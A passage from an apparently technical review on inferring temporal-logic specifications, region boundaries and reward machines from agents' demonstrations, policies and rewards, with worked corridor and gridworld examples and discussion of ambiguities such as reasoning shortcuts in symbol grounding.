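The feature map η converts the state into the quantities that define the region. The function g gives the region's general shape, and the numbers in θ set its boundary. For a robot arm with seven joints, the state is the seven joint angles, and η computes the hand's position from them. If the region is a box, θ contains six numbers, an upper and a lower limit in each of three dimensions, and p is true when the hand is inside the box. The learner is given η, g and the number of propositions, and has to find θ.

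### What a bend in the path shows

The method rests on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test that a solution to a constrained problem must pass if no small change can improve it. It helps to picture the path as a taut string. The string runs straight where nothing touches it, and where it bends, something must be pressing on it hard enough to balance its pull. The KKT conditions make the same demands of a trajectory. It must obey every constraint. A constraint can only push, and only at points where the trajectory touches its boundary. At every point, the pushes must cancel the pull toward lower cost. For a single point x, the last three demands are

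∇c(x) + Σ λ_k ∇g_k(x) = 0, with λ_k ≥ 0 and λ_k g_k(x) = 0

where ∇c(x) is the direction in which the cost rises fastest and λ_k is the strength of the push from constraint k. An engineer usually knows the constraints and solves for the trajectory. Chou and colleagues know the trajectory and solve for θ and the λs.

Suppose someone walks from (0, 0) to (4, 0) by way of (2, 1), in two straight lines, because that is the shortest route that visits a certain rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The walk is 4.47 units long instead of 4. Moving the bend down slightly would shorten the walk by about 0.89 times the size of the move, while a tiny move sideways would make almost no difference. The rectangle's bottom edge must therefore be at height 1, or the walker could have taken a shorter route. The left edge can lie anywhere up to x = 2, the right edge anywhere from x = 2 onward, and the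 top edge anywhere from height 1 upward, so the rectangle could be one unit wide or a thousand.

A less symmetrical detour determines more of the region's boundary. If the walker goes through (3, 1), moving the bend left would also shorten the walk, so the region's left edge must be at 3 and its bottom edge at 1.

The bend at (2, 1) could also come from a thin wall across the direct route, with its top at height 1. The wall would block downward movement at the same point and push equally hard, so "visit this region" and "avoid that wall" both satisfy the KKT conditions. In Chou and colleagues' formulation, a point on a boundary may count as inside or outside, and the solver uses whichever reading satisfies the conditions, which here both do. A second walk could distinguish the two, for example one from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which stays on the near side of the wall. If there is only a wall to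 avoid, the walker has no reason to leave the straight line.

Many values of θ usually fit, so the method can also identify points where they all agree on p. A point belongs to the guaranteed region of p if p holds there for every θ that satisfies the KKT conditions, and to the guaranteed exterior if p fails there for every such θ. To test whether a point is in the guaranteed region, the method adds the constraint that p fails there and solves the program again. If no solution exists, the point is in the guaranteed region.

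If the observer knows that the walker was visiting a region at the bend, then (2, 1) is the only point certain to be inside it. Every point below height 1 is certain to be outside, and the rest are undecided. A cautious planner would therefore go through (2, 1) to visit the region and stay below height 1 to avoid it. A second walk from (0, 4) to (4, 4) that dips to (2, 3) would show that the region's top edge is at height 3 and that the whole segment between the two bends is inside it.

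### Searching for the formula at the same time

When the formula is also unknown, the program represents it as a graph whose nodes are propositions and operators. For example, "eventually p₁ and eventually p₂" takes five nodes. Yes-or-no variables determine which proposition or operator each node is, how the nodes connect, and whether each part of the formula is true at each time step. These variables and the KKT conditions form a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The search starts with small graphs and adds a node when no smaller formula works.

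The demonstrations are all good examples, so the formula "true" fits them. Kasenberg and Scheutz handled this problem by comparing the agent with a random one. Chou and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator tries to minimize an objective, such as path length. If a trajectory with a lower objective value was physically possible and the demonstrator did not take it, the formula must have ruled it out. For each candidate formula, the program searches for a trajectory that satisfies the candidate and has a lower objective value than the demonstration. If it finds one, it rejects the candidate and adds the trajectory to its bad examples. In the planar case, the straight walk of length 4 satisfies "true", so the program rejects "true".

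This loop also detects mistakes that the KKT conditions don't. A wall that reaches down only to height −0.5 satisfies those conditions, because no small change shortens the walk over the top. But the walk underneath is shorter, at 4.12 units, so such a wall cannot explain why the walker went over it.

People rarely demonstrate a task at the lowest possible cost, so the method allows a slack δ and counts a trajectory as a counterexample only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If δ is too large, the method can no longer rule out the formula "true", which every trajectory satisfies. This happens in the planar walk with δ = 0.12, where the threshold is 3.99 and the straight line no longer counts as a counterexample. The method can also reject the correct formula if δ is too small. Chou and colleagues estimate δ by having the demonstrator repeat the task and fitting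 a statistical distribution to the costs. In a simulated test with 25 repetitions, the best cost was 3.274 and the true optimum was 3.25. The estimated δ was 0.008, just above the true 0.007. They expect inefficient demonstrations to distort the learned edges more than the structure of the formula, because an edge moves with the point where the path touches it, whereas only a few groups of formulas differ in optimal cost.

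Rejecting formulas one by one is slow, so the method can apply an additional filter, called spec-optimality. It takes one proposition at one time step and considers flipping its truth value. The demonstration passes if any of the following is true:

- The path would still be locally optimal without the constraint from that proposition, so obeying it cost nothing.
- The formula would become false, so the original value was needed.
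- The path could not have the flipped value at that point, because the point is not on the region's boundary.

A demonstration that passes this test for every proposition and time step is 1-spec-optimal. The same test with μ values flipped together defines μ-spec-optimality. Every visit or avoidance that adds to the demonstration's cost must therefore be needed to satisfy the formula. Suppose a path bends to touch region p₁ and later bends again to touch p₂. The demonstration fails under "eventually p₁ or eventually p₂", because the demonstrator could have shortened the path by skipping either visit. It passes under "eventually p₂, but not before p₁", which requires both visits.

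Order is harder to check this way, because flipping a few values along the recorded path does not reveal that visiting the regions in the opposite order would have been more efficient. That requires a new path, which the counterexample search can find. Raising μ removes more wrong formulas before the search starts, and Chou and colleagues prove that it never removes a formula under which the demonstrations are globally optimal. However, it also makes the optimization problem larger.

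### The experiments

The four main experiments in the journal version differ a good deal in how much the program already knew about the regions:

| Task | Demonstrations | Knowledge of the regions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot fetching coffee | 1, then 2 | Exact | One ordering missing after the first demonstration, correct formula after the second |
| Simulated seven-joint arm serving a drink | 2 | Estimates, with small adjustments allowed | Correct formula on the third candidate, 30 minutes per candidate |
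| Simulated quadrotor inspecting a building | 4 | Box shape, and that the building stands on the ground | Correct formula from two demonstrations onward; a solution took 44 minutes |
| Physical seven-joint arm delivering groceries | 1 | Exact, for 15 propositions | Learned the delivery task |

The coffee robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. On the first floor plan, the shortest route already reached the coffee machine before the goal, so the program did not learn that the order mattered. On the second, the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal, and the program learned the rule from the extra distance. The first case presents the same difficulty as the levels where pursuing a proxy goal also achieves the true one.

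The drink-serving arm had to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, holding it upright after the grasp. The vocabulary also included a second cup and a handover area, both irrelevant to the task. Both human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, passed through the handover area, yet the learned formula left it out because passing through did not make the motion less efficient. The program found the correct formula despite a loose allowance of δ = 0.7. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the method can learn regions, because the program started from estimates of the kind a vision system might provide and could change the numbers for each region by at most 0.05 in total. It left most of them unchanged and slightly shrank two boxes, because a tighter box fit the KKT conditions better.

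The quadrotor is the better test. Its state has 12 dimensions, and the program had to find three regions to visit, a building to avoid, the formula and the weights in the cost function. After one demonstration, it had swapped the building with one of the regions, so the ambiguity in the planar example does occur in practice. It found the correct formula from two demonstrations and the exact cost weights from four, and the guaranteed regions grew as demonstrations were added. On the physical arm, all the propositions were given, including nine for distractor objects, and the program learned only the formula's structure.

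### Thresholds on given signals

Related work uses signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces propositions with thresholds on measured quantities. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), a predicate has the form aᵀx ≥ b, meaning that a weighted sum of the signals x is at least b. The operators have time intervals, so a formula can require a signal to pass a threshold within a certain number of steps. The learner receives trajectories labelled desired or undesired and looks for a formula that distinguishes the two.

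The labels narrow down a threshold but don't determine it exactly. Suppose the signal is a walker's height and the goal is "eventually, height ≥ b". If the desired walks peak at 1 and 1.4 and the undesired ones at 0.3 and 0.6, any b above 0.6 and up to 1 separates them. A learner could choose the value with the widest margin, 0.8, but the walks are equally consistent with every other value in that range. The method of Chou and colleagues places the edge at exactly 1 from the single walk through (2, 1), if the walker was minimizing distance. This method doesn't need undesired walks, but the observer must at least partly know what the demonstrator was trying to minimize.

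Chou and colleagues compare their method with TeLEx, an earlier program by Jha and colleagues that also learns only from successful demonstrations. TeLEx takes a formula in parametric STL, which has adjustable thresholds, and chooses values that the data only just satisfy. In the test, both programs were given the formula "eventually visit the box" and had to find three of the box's four edges. Several runs of TeLEx produced different boxes, all of which fitted the data tightly. The guaranteed region from Chou and colleagues' method matched the true box exactly. The demonstrator was minimizing distance, as their method assumes, so the test shows how much that assumption helps when it is true. It does not show how the programs would compare on data from a demonstrator who takes longer routes than necessary.

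### What the guarantee takes for granted

Chou and colleagues prove that if the grammar contains a formula under which every demonstration has the lowest possible cost, their search returns one. For a known formula and cost function, they also prove that the guaranteed region lies within the true one. The proofs assume a planner that always finds a trajectory if there is one, which was not guaranteed for the planner in most of their experiments. They also assume that the true parameters lie in the space the program searches. This second assumption matters more for a missing proposition, and the argument for the guaranteed region depends on it directly. The true θ satisfies the KKT conditions, so it is one of the candidates, and a point inside every candidate region must be inside the true one. The argument fails if no θ can produce the shape of the true region.

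Suppose the region is a disc of radius 1 centered on (2, 2), but the program assumes it is a rectangle. Four walks, one along each side, bend to touch the disc at (2, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 2). If the visits are known to be at the bends, these points fix all four edges of a square from 1 to 3 in each direction, and the program reports that the whole square is guaranteed to be in the region. But about 21% of the square is outside the disc, including the point (1.1, 1.1), which is 1.27 units from the center. This error can't be detected from the demonstrations, because all four are also optimal for the square.

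The number of propositions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a walker goes from (0, 0) to (8, 0) and has to visit two regions, one with its lower right corner at (2, 1) and one with its lower left corner at (6, 1). The shortest route goes through both corners and is 8.47 units long. If the walker instead only had to avoid a rectangular obstacle between those corners, extending from height −3 to height 1, the same route would be optimal. A learner that allows only one proposition would return "always avoid the obstacle" and fit the data perfectly. Allowing two would not help here, because the method returns the shortest consistent formula, and the formula for avoiding one obstacle is shorter than the formula for visiting two regions.

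The region the program learns also depends on the feature map η, which someone chooses before the search begins. Suppose a coin is at (2, 1) in every demonstration. If η returns the walker's position, the program learns a region around (2, 1). If η returns the walker's position relative to the coin, the program learns a region around (0, 0) in those coordinates, which is the proposition `coin`. Both regions explain every walk as long as the coin stays at (2, 1), but the program cannot choose between them because η is already fixed. Including both maps would give the program two propositions that are true at the same points in the data, so the observer would face the problem from the last section again.

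Even when the state contains the coin's position, the form of the propositions can make `coin` hard to express. *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal constraints from demonstrations, using atomic predicates that each compare a single state variable with a learned threshold. If the corridor's two variables are the agent's cell and the coin's cell, `right_end` is one such predicate, "the agent's cell is greater than 4". But `coin` requires the two variables to be equal, which no threshold on one variable can express, so it takes a long formula that covers the cells case by case. The weighted sums in STL can express `coin` with two thresholds, which require the difference between the cells to be at least 0 and at most 0. Both approaches learn their thresholds from data, but on the same recordings a preference for short formulas would favor `right_end` in both, and much more strongly in *ILCL*.

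## Recovering labels and reward machine together from an agent's policy

In the last section, someone always chose which quantities define a region and its general shape. If an environment has finitely many states, an observer can drop both choices and allow a proposition to be true in any set of states. Evidence about that set must then come from elsewhere, such as the agent's memory. If an agent behaves differently in cell 4 after a trip to cell 5, something about the trip mattered to the agent.

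*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses this idea to find a reward machine when the observer knows the labels but sees neither the rewards nor the machine's state. A 2026 extension does not need the labels either. It uses only the states the agent passes through and the agent's history policy, which gives the probability of each action given the current state and the states before it.

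### Different behavior means a different machine state

The agent itself knows which state its reward machine is in. It chooses an action a with probability π(a | s, v), where s is the environment state and v the machine state. The observer doesn't see v, but v depends only on the labels so far, so the history policy π_h satisfies

π_h(a | s, τ) = π(a | s, δ*(v_I, L(τ)))

Here τ is a history that ends in s, L(τ) is its label trace, and δ* gives the state the machine reaches from its initial state v_I after reading the whole trace.

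The key lemma is that if two histories τ and τ′ end in the same environment state, but the agent's action probabilities differ after them, then they end in different machine states. This is because the action probabilities depend only on the environment state s and the machine state v.

The agents in this work maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, so they favor better actions but still sometimes take worse ones. Every possible path therefore occurs eventually, and even a small difference in expected future reward changes the action probabilities. Suppose the corridor agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the coin in cell 5 and nothing afterwards. With the discount factor of 0.9 and the randomness weight of 1 that Shehab and colleagues use in their examples, an agent in cell 4 that has not yet reached the coin steps right with probability 0.63. After it has reached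 the coin, it has no reward left to earn and steps right from cell 4 with probability 0.5. So the histories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 must end in different machine states.

The converse of the lemma is false, because an agent may behave identically in two different machine states. Shehab and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. After success it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and after failure it receives 0. In both cases its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fit this behavior. The smallest has three states, one fewer than the true machine, because the robot behaves the same way after success as after failure.

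### From pairs of histories to constraints

The program searches for the labels and the machine by solving a Boolean satisfiability problem, which means checking whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every constraint is met. Some variables represent "label k moves the machine from state i to state j", and others represent "environment state s has label k". Each environment state must have exactly one label, and each label must lead from each machine state to exactly one next state. For each pair of histories that the lemma separates, called a negative example, another constraint requires the two histories to end in different machine states.

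In the corridor, let the machine have two states, v₀ and v₁, and allow two labels, a and b. Call the label of cell 1 a. If x is the machine state after the history 1, 2, 3, 4, the longer history continues from x into cell 5 and back to cell 4. The negative example therefore requires

δ(δ(x, L(5)), L(4)) ≠ x

Suppose cells 4 and 5 had the same label. With only two machine states, a label can leave the state unchanged, swap the two states, or send both to the same one. In the first two cases, reading the label twice returns the machine to x. In the third, x must already be the state the label leads to, because the machine has just read this label in cell 4, so reading it twice more leaves the machine in x. All three cases violate the constraint, so cells 4 and 5 must have different labels. The program can derive this from one difference in behavior, without any reward or label as input.

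Other pairs of histories rule out all but one of the remaining solutions. For example, the agent can begin by bumping into the left wall, which gives the history 1, 1. Neither this history nor the history 1 can end in the same machine state as a history that visits cell 5 and returns to cell 1. There are only two machine states, so the histories 1 and 1, 1 must end in the same one, which means label a cannot swap the states. In the solution that remains, cells 1 to 4 have label a, which never changes the machine's state, and cell 5 has label b, which moves the machine to v₁ permanently. This is the coin machine from the first section without its rewards. In the known-label method, Shehab and colleagues then find the rewards with standard inverse reinforcement learning.

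The argument relied on limiting the machine to two states. With three states, a single label for the whole corridor would satisfy the first constraint, because a machine that cycles through its states would be in different states after four and six labels. A longer pair of histories rules out this machine. The histories 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 have two and eight labels, and the cycle would put both in the same state.

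### How long the histories need to be

Since histories can be arbitrarily long, there is always another pair to check. But histories of up to

l* = |S| · u_max²

states are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of machine states. The number of labels does not appear in the formula.

The proof assumes that some wrong solution satisfies every constraint from histories of length up to l* but fails on a longer pair. The agent acts differently after the two histories in this pair, so the true machine ends in different states, but the wrong solution puts both in the same state. At each step of a history, the environment, the true machine and the wrong machine are each in some state. There are at most |S| · u_max² combinations of these states, so a longer history must repeat one. Removing the part between the two occurrences leaves a possible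 path, because the environment state is the same on both sides of the cut, and this path ends in the same three states as the original. This can be repeated for both histories until neither is longer than l*. The agent still acts differently after them, and the wrong solution still puts them in the same machine state. But the constraints already included this shorter pair, so the solution cannot have satisfied them all.

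For the corridor, l* is 5 · 2² = 20. For a patrol task on a 4×4 grid with four machine states, it is 16 · 4² = 256, and nobody could check every history of that length. In the patrol experiment, the number of histories grew nearly fourfold with each extra step, from 6,895 at depth 6 to about 382,000 at depth 9.

Depth 9 was enough, which a program can confirm by listing every remaining solution. The true solution satisfies the constraints at any depth, so if all the remaining solutions are equal up to renaming, longer histories cannot change the answer. The bound guarantees that the search can end, and in practice this check ended it.

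### The two grid tasks

In the patrol task, four groups of cells form rooms A, B, C and D, and a robot must visit them in that order, occasionally slipping into a neighboring cell. From the depth-9 history policy, the program found 36 solutions. All of them divided the 16 cells into rooms correctly and had the right machine, and they differed only in the names of states and labels. The initial machine state and the first cell's label are fixed, but the other three states can exchange names in 3! = 6 ways, and so can the other three labels, which gives 6 · 6 = 36 solutions. The program also recovered the labels and machine when the rooms had irregular, Tetris-like shapes, as expected, since it assumes nothing about shape.

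In the other task, a warehouse robot had to go back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. Depth 9 was again enough, and the program correctly separated the pickup cell, the drop-off cell, the danger zone and the remaining cells. It found 12 solutions, or 2! · 3!, the number of renamings for three machine states and four labels.

Recovering labels isn't quite the same as recovering propositions. The formulation gives every state exactly one symbol, so a cell where both `coin` and `right_end` are true gets one symbol for the combination. Four room labels could stand for four propositions, one for each room, or for the four true/false combinations of two propositions, such as "in A or B" and "in A or C". Ignoring renaming and negation, there are three ways to choose such a pair, and the agent's behavior gives no reason to prefer any of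 them.

The known-label method gives some idea of what it costs not to know the labels in the patrol task:

| Setting | Longest history | Negative examples | Solutions | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels known | 6 | 168,341 | 6 | 7 seconds |
| Labels unknown, all histories | 9 | about 414 million | 36 | about 2 hours |
| Labels unknown, selected histories | 13 | about 292,000 | 36 | about 40 minutes |

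When the labels were known, Shehab and colleagues reduced the solver time to 0.8 seconds by assuming that repeating a label has no further effect, so AAB and AB count as the same sequence. An observer who doesn't know which cells share a label can't merge histories this way. Storing the 414 million negative examples took about 25 gigabytes, but the solver received only a random sample of at most 5,000 for each final cell. These samples were enough to recover the right solutions, so most of the examples must have been redundant.

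### Choosing which histories to ask about

The last row of the table comes from a program that starts with short histories and then selects longer ones to query. It samples the remaining solutions and searches for pairs of histories that end in the same cell and on which those solutions disagree. A pair gets the highest possible score, 50, if 50 of 100 sampled solutions put both histories in the same machine state and the other 50 do not. The program then looks up the agent's action probabilities for the 250 highest-scoring pairs. If the probabilities differ between the two histories in a pair, the solutions that put both in the same state are wrong. If the probabilities are the same, no solutions can be ruled out, because the lemma does not imply that histories with the same probabilities share a state. The approach resembles Roy and Huang's distinguishing queries, but uses the agent's behavior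 instead of a teacher's answer.

For the patrol task, the search began at depth 6 with 1,152 solutions, or about 32 after grouping those that differ only in names. With samples of 200 solutions, 96.6% of 30 trials had narrowed the 1,152 to the correct 36 by depth 13, compared with 83.3% with samples of 100. When the program chose pairs at random, an average of 378 solutions remained. In the warehouse, the search began at depth 3 with more than 150,000 solutions. With samples of 100, all 15 trials reached the correct set by depth 12, while random pairs produced no useful constraints even at depth 20.

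The selective search took 59 minutes, including the time spent looking for useful pairs, and the exhaustive one took two hours. About 2,350 of the selective search's 2,417 seconds of solver time went into the initial problem at depth 6, so the later questions added little. The reduction in memory was much larger, with negative examples taking up 0.15 gigabytes instead of 25.

### What the observer has to know

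These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to infer a goal without supplying its labels, but the program received exact action probabilities, which nobody has when watching a real agent. An observer of the corridor would need about 240 visits to cell 4 after each of the two histories to tell a probability of 0.63 from one of 0.5 with the usual statistical safeguards. Each apparent difference also becomes a strict constraint, so a single false difference can rule out the true solution. The journal version of the known-label method, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the method to demonstrations and applies it to a robot arm with continuous states and to data from experiments with mice. Learning from a limited number of recordings when the labels are unknown remains future work.

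The lemma requires the agent's choices to depend only on the environment state and the machine state, but it doesn't require the agent to be optimal. If an agent has a habit that depends on its past but is unrelated to its task, the program will treat the habit as part of the task. Fitting rewards requires the stronger assumption that the agent is optimal.

Another limit is that the satisfiability search can find a label only if the label changes what the agent does later, as each room does in the patrol task. Suppose instead that the corridor agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in cell 5. Its history makes no difference to its choices, so there are no negative examples, and a machine with one state satisfies every constraint, whatever the labels. Inverse reinforcement learning over the individual cells could still find that cell 5 is rewarding, but the satisfiability search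 would contribute nothing. The same happens with a fixed penalty for each step on a wet floor.

### The vocabulary moves into the states

The observer must also set a maximum number of labels. One label per environment state, or 16 for the 4×4 grid, is always enough, because any machine that reads coarser labels can be rewritten to read the states directly. If L assigns label k to state s, the new machine responds to s as the old one did to k. A limit below 16 forces the program to group the grid's states, which is how it finds the four rooms.

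The method can supply a missing proposition, but only one that can be defined over the given states. Someone still has to choose those states, and that choice limits the possible labels, because two situations recorded as the same state cannot receive different labels. In the worked example, a state was just the agent's cell, and the program found a label that is true in cell 5. The coin was always in that cell, so calling the label `coin` or `right_end` is the reader's interpretation.

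Adding the coin's cell to the state gives 25 states, but if the coin is always in cell 5, the agent visits only five of them. The other 20 appear in no history and in no constraint. With two labels, there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to label them, and all fit equally well. In one, b means `coin`, and in another it means `right_end`. The methods in the last section could extend a region beyond the demonstrations because they assumed a shape for it. Here the program treats "the agent and the coin are both in cell 3" and "both are in cell 5" as unrelated states, so labeling one doesn't constrain the label of the other. Listing the solutions reveals this ambiguity, but a search that keeps only one of two coextensive propositions hides it.

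If the states leave out something the agent responds to, the program may wrongly treat the agent's reaction as memory of the path the agent took. A later section covers how the lemma can also help detect such omissions. Camera images are also difficult because an observer may never see exactly the same image twice, so methods that ground symbols in images need other ways to tell which images belong together.

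### Learning the triggers from rewards

An observer who can see the rewards has more direct evidence. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, also learn a reward machine without being given propositions or a labelling function. They look for reward conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state produce different rewards. Suppose the corridor agent steps from cell 4 into cell 5, goes back and repeats the step. It earns 1 the first time and 0 the second, so something that affects the reward must have changed in between.

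Their program assigns a machine state to each moment of every recorded trajectory so that no conflict remains once the machine states before and after each step are considered. A hidden trigger is a step that moves the machine to a different state. The program uses integer linear programming to find the assignment with the fewest triggers, starting with two machine states and adding more if no assignment works. An agent that learns by trial and error then acts on the result, and whenever it meets a new conflict, the program adds that trajectory to its data and solves the problem again.

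In an office gridworld, agents learned to act optimally in all four test tasks. Total solving time rose from about 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee to 12,000 seconds for patrolling four rooms. In another environment, where an agent cooks, eats and leaves, rewards along the way made learning much easier because they record what has already happened. The program needed 4.4 seconds on average when each stage had its own reward, and 1,103 seconds when the agent received the total only at the end. When the task also included washing up, the program took 154 seconds on average with rewards along the way, but without them it had found no stable solution after 100,000 seconds. Hyde and Santos assume that states and actions are discrete, and that rewards are free of noise and depend only on the history.

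Their triggers are even more specific than labels on states. Entering a coffee tile from the left and entering it from above are separate steps, and nothing groups them into a proposition `coffee`. Preferring fewer triggers doesn't always identify the right one either. In the corridor example, the machine could change state when the agent enters cell 5 or when it leaves. Each solution needs one trigger, and they predict the same rewards on every possible path because the agent must leave the cell before it can enter it again.

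The goal inferred from an agent's rewards can also differ from the goal inferred from its behavior. In CoinRun, a method that learns from rewards would look for a trigger at the coin, and an observer could tell only from the trained agent's behavior that it was pursuing something else.

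## Grounding symbols in images from rewards or a few labels

A neural network can group camera images that never repeat exactly, because it tends to give similar outputs for similar images, but it needs a training signal. One option is to label thousands of images by hand. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) instead train the network using the rewards an agent collects while learning.

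They assume that the agent already has the reward machine for its task. The machine uses symbols such as `pickaxe` and `door`, but the agent cannot recognize either one in an image. The vocabulary and the way its propositions combine are therefore fixed, and the agent has to learn only the grounding.

### From an image to a predicted reward

The first part of the system is the grounder, a neural network that takes an image and outputs a probability for each symbol. The probabilities add up to 1 because the method assumes that exactly one symbol is true of each image. An extra symbol, `empty`, is true when the agent is not on any item.

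The second part is the reward machine, written as matrices. Each symbol i has a matrix M_i, whose entry in row q and column q′ is the probability that the symbol moves the machine from state q to state q′. If the machine is known, every entry is 0 or 1. Since the grounder is unsure about the symbol, the system can't be sure of the machine state either. It therefore keeps a probability for each state in a vector q_t and updates it after each image:

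q_t = Σ_i p_t[i] · (q_{t−1} M_i)

Here p_t[i] is the grounder's probability for symbol i at step t. The formula computes the machine's next state under each symbol and averages the results. Another matrix then turns q_t into probabilities for the possible rewards. In this version, each machine state has its own reward, which the machine emits for as long as it stays in that state.

Take the corridor again, with an image of the corridor as the state and the symbols `coin` and `empty`. The machine starts in v₀, which has reward 0, and `coin` moves it to v₁, which has reward 1. Suppose that before the current image the system gives v₀ probability 0.9 and v₁ probability 0.1, and that the grounder gives the image 0.7 for `coin` and 0.3 for `empty`. If the symbol is `coin`, the machine is certainly in v₁ afterwards. If it is `empty`, nothing changes. The update is

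q_t = 0.7 · (0, 1) + 0.3 · (0.9, 0.1) = (0.27, 0.73)

so the system predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.73. If the agent does receive 1, the error is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. With a probability of 0.8 for `coin`, the prediction would have been 0.82 and the error 0.20. Every step in this calculation is differentiable, so a standard training procedure can work back from the error to the network's weights and adjust them to raise the probability of `coin` for this image. If the reward had been 0, the same procedure would have lowered it.

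Some images have no effect on training. Once the system assigns probability 1 to the machine being in v₁, it predicts a reward of 1 whatever the grounder outputs, so the error doesn't depend on the image.

The full method alternates between reinforcement learning and training the grounder. The agent's policy receives the current image and the state probabilities q_t. Every 120 episodes, the method retrains the grounder on the images and rewards collected so far.

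### Why a reward at the end gives little information

Umili and colleagues tested the method in a small gridworld modeled on the video game Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. One task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Its machine has eight states, one for each subset of the three the agent may have visited.

Suppose the agent receives a reward only when it has visited all three items. Every reward in a failed episode is then zero, and a grounder that outputs `empty` for every image predicts those rewards perfectly. A successful episode gives slightly more information, because the last image must show the agent on one of the three items. But it doesn't reveal which one, or which earlier images showed the other two.

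To get around this, Umili and colleagues let the reward depend on how far the machine is from its goal state. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. The eight machine states now have four reward levels, for zero, one, two or three items visited. When the agent reaches a new item, the reward changes, which indicates that the image at that step shows an item.

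Even shaped rewards can leave a symbol ungrounded for a long time. *Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which an agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem and then go to a door, while avoiding lava. The door affected the reward only once the agent had both items, so the grounder could learn to recognize it only from completed episodes, which were rare until the agent had a good policy. The system predicted rewards fairly accurately from early in the 1,000 training episodes, but its accuracy on individual symbols did not peak until about episode 800. A system that predicts rewards well may therefore still ground symbols poorly.

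### Wrong groundings that no reward can expose

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding that still predicts every observed reward correctly. Umili and colleagues study shortcuts that consistently rename symbols, for example by calling every pickaxe `lava` and all lava `pickaxe`. They write a renaming as a map α from the set of symbols to itself, which may give two symbols the same name. A shortcut is unremovable if it gives the right rewards for every possible sequence of symbols, because no further data could rule it out.

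For the task of visiting the pickaxe, lava and door in any order, the unremovable shortcuts can be counted by hand. α can send each of the five symbols to any of the five, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible maps.

- Visiting any one of the three required items raises the reward, so α must give each of them the name of a required item.
- Visiting two different required items raises the reward twice, so no two of them can share a name. That leaves 3! = 6 ways to name the three.
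- The gem and the empty cells never change the reward, so each must be called either `gem` or `empty`. That gives 2² = 4 ways.

Twenty-four maps (6 · 4) leave every reward unchanged. The identity is the correct grounding, and the other 23 are wrong.

Shaped rewards don't reduce this number, because the same 24 maps remain when the agent is rewarded only for completing the task. An episode that visits all three items must still count as a success after renaming, so the items must have three different required names. The gem can't share a name with any of them, because visiting it could then replace visiting that item and turn a failure into a success. Shaping helps the grounder learn from a limited number of episodes, but it can't determine which of the three items is the pickaxe.

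The same reasoning explains the counts for all eight tasks that Umili and colleagues tested, each with five symbols, a to e:

| Task | Calculation | Maps that preserve the task |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 2! · 3³ | 54 |
| Visit a, b and c | 3! · 2² | 24 |
| Visit a, then b | 3³ | 27 |
| Visit a, then b; also visit c | 2² | 4 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c | 2! · 2² | 8 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c and d | 2! · 2² | 8 |
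| Visit a, then b; avoid c | 2² | 4 |
| Visit a, then b; avoid c and d | 2² | 4 |

The average is 27.3 for the four tasks without avoidance and 6 for the four with avoidance. The factorials come from items that the agent can visit in any order, and the powers from symbols that the machine treats the same way. A task allows fewer errors when it gives each symbol a different role.

Checking all 3,125 maps one at a time took an average of 435 seconds per task for the first group and 400 for the second, while Umili and colleagues' algorithm took 0.6 and 0.2 seconds. The algorithm starts with sequences of one symbol, discards a map as soon as the original and renamed sequences give different rewards, and tries longer sequences only for the maps that remain. It also stops extending a sequence when further symbols can't make a difference, for instance because the original and renamed sequences have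 both brought the machine to a state it can never leave. An observer can run this check before collecting any data.

The count assumes that the grounder treats all images of an item alike, which a real network doesn't have to do. On a 4×4 grid with one cell for each item, the task involves three cells and leaves 13 others. A grounder could label each of the 13 either `gem` or `empty`, independently of the rest, and still predict every reward. With the six ways of naming the required items, there are 6 · 2¹³ = 49,152 such groundings. Most are haphazard, and training may never produce them, but all of them are consistent with the rewards.

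### When a swapped symbol matters

Swapping two symbols usually doesn't harm the agent's own training. If the grounder labels the lava `pickaxe` and the pickaxe `lava`, the machine still counts the visited items correctly. When the agent visits the lava, the machine enters the state meant for a visit to the pickaxe, but this happens every time, so the policy can learn what the state actually indicates.

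The swap does matter to someone who wants to know the agent's goal. A monitor displaying the machine state would show that the agent has reached the pickaxe when it is standing in lava. The swap also matters if someone reuses the grounder for a new task. An agent with the swapped symbols, told to reach the pickaxe and never touch the lava, would walk into the lava and avoid the pickaxe.

*Visual Reward Machines* gives a direct example, from a test on 40 prepared episodes of 30 images each. The pickaxe and the gem could be collected in either order, so the rewards did not distinguish them. The grounder's accuracy on single images therefore stayed below 100%, although its accuracy on reward sequences could still reach the maximum. An ordinary recurrent network, trained to predict the rewards without the machine, reached only 40% on the sequences. Knowing the machine helped predict the rewards,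 but it did not determine which symbol stood for the pickaxe and which for the gem.

The main experiments in the 2024 paper are harder to interpret. Agents with a learned grounding earned nearly as much reward as agents with the true labelling function, and generally much more than agents that used a recurrent network as memory. This is evidence, as Umili and colleagues say, that the method makes good use of a task description whose symbols have no grounding. But the main results are training rewards, which can't show whether the learned grounding is correct, since 23 wrong renamings would earn just as much reward in the task worked out above.

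### Learning the machine too

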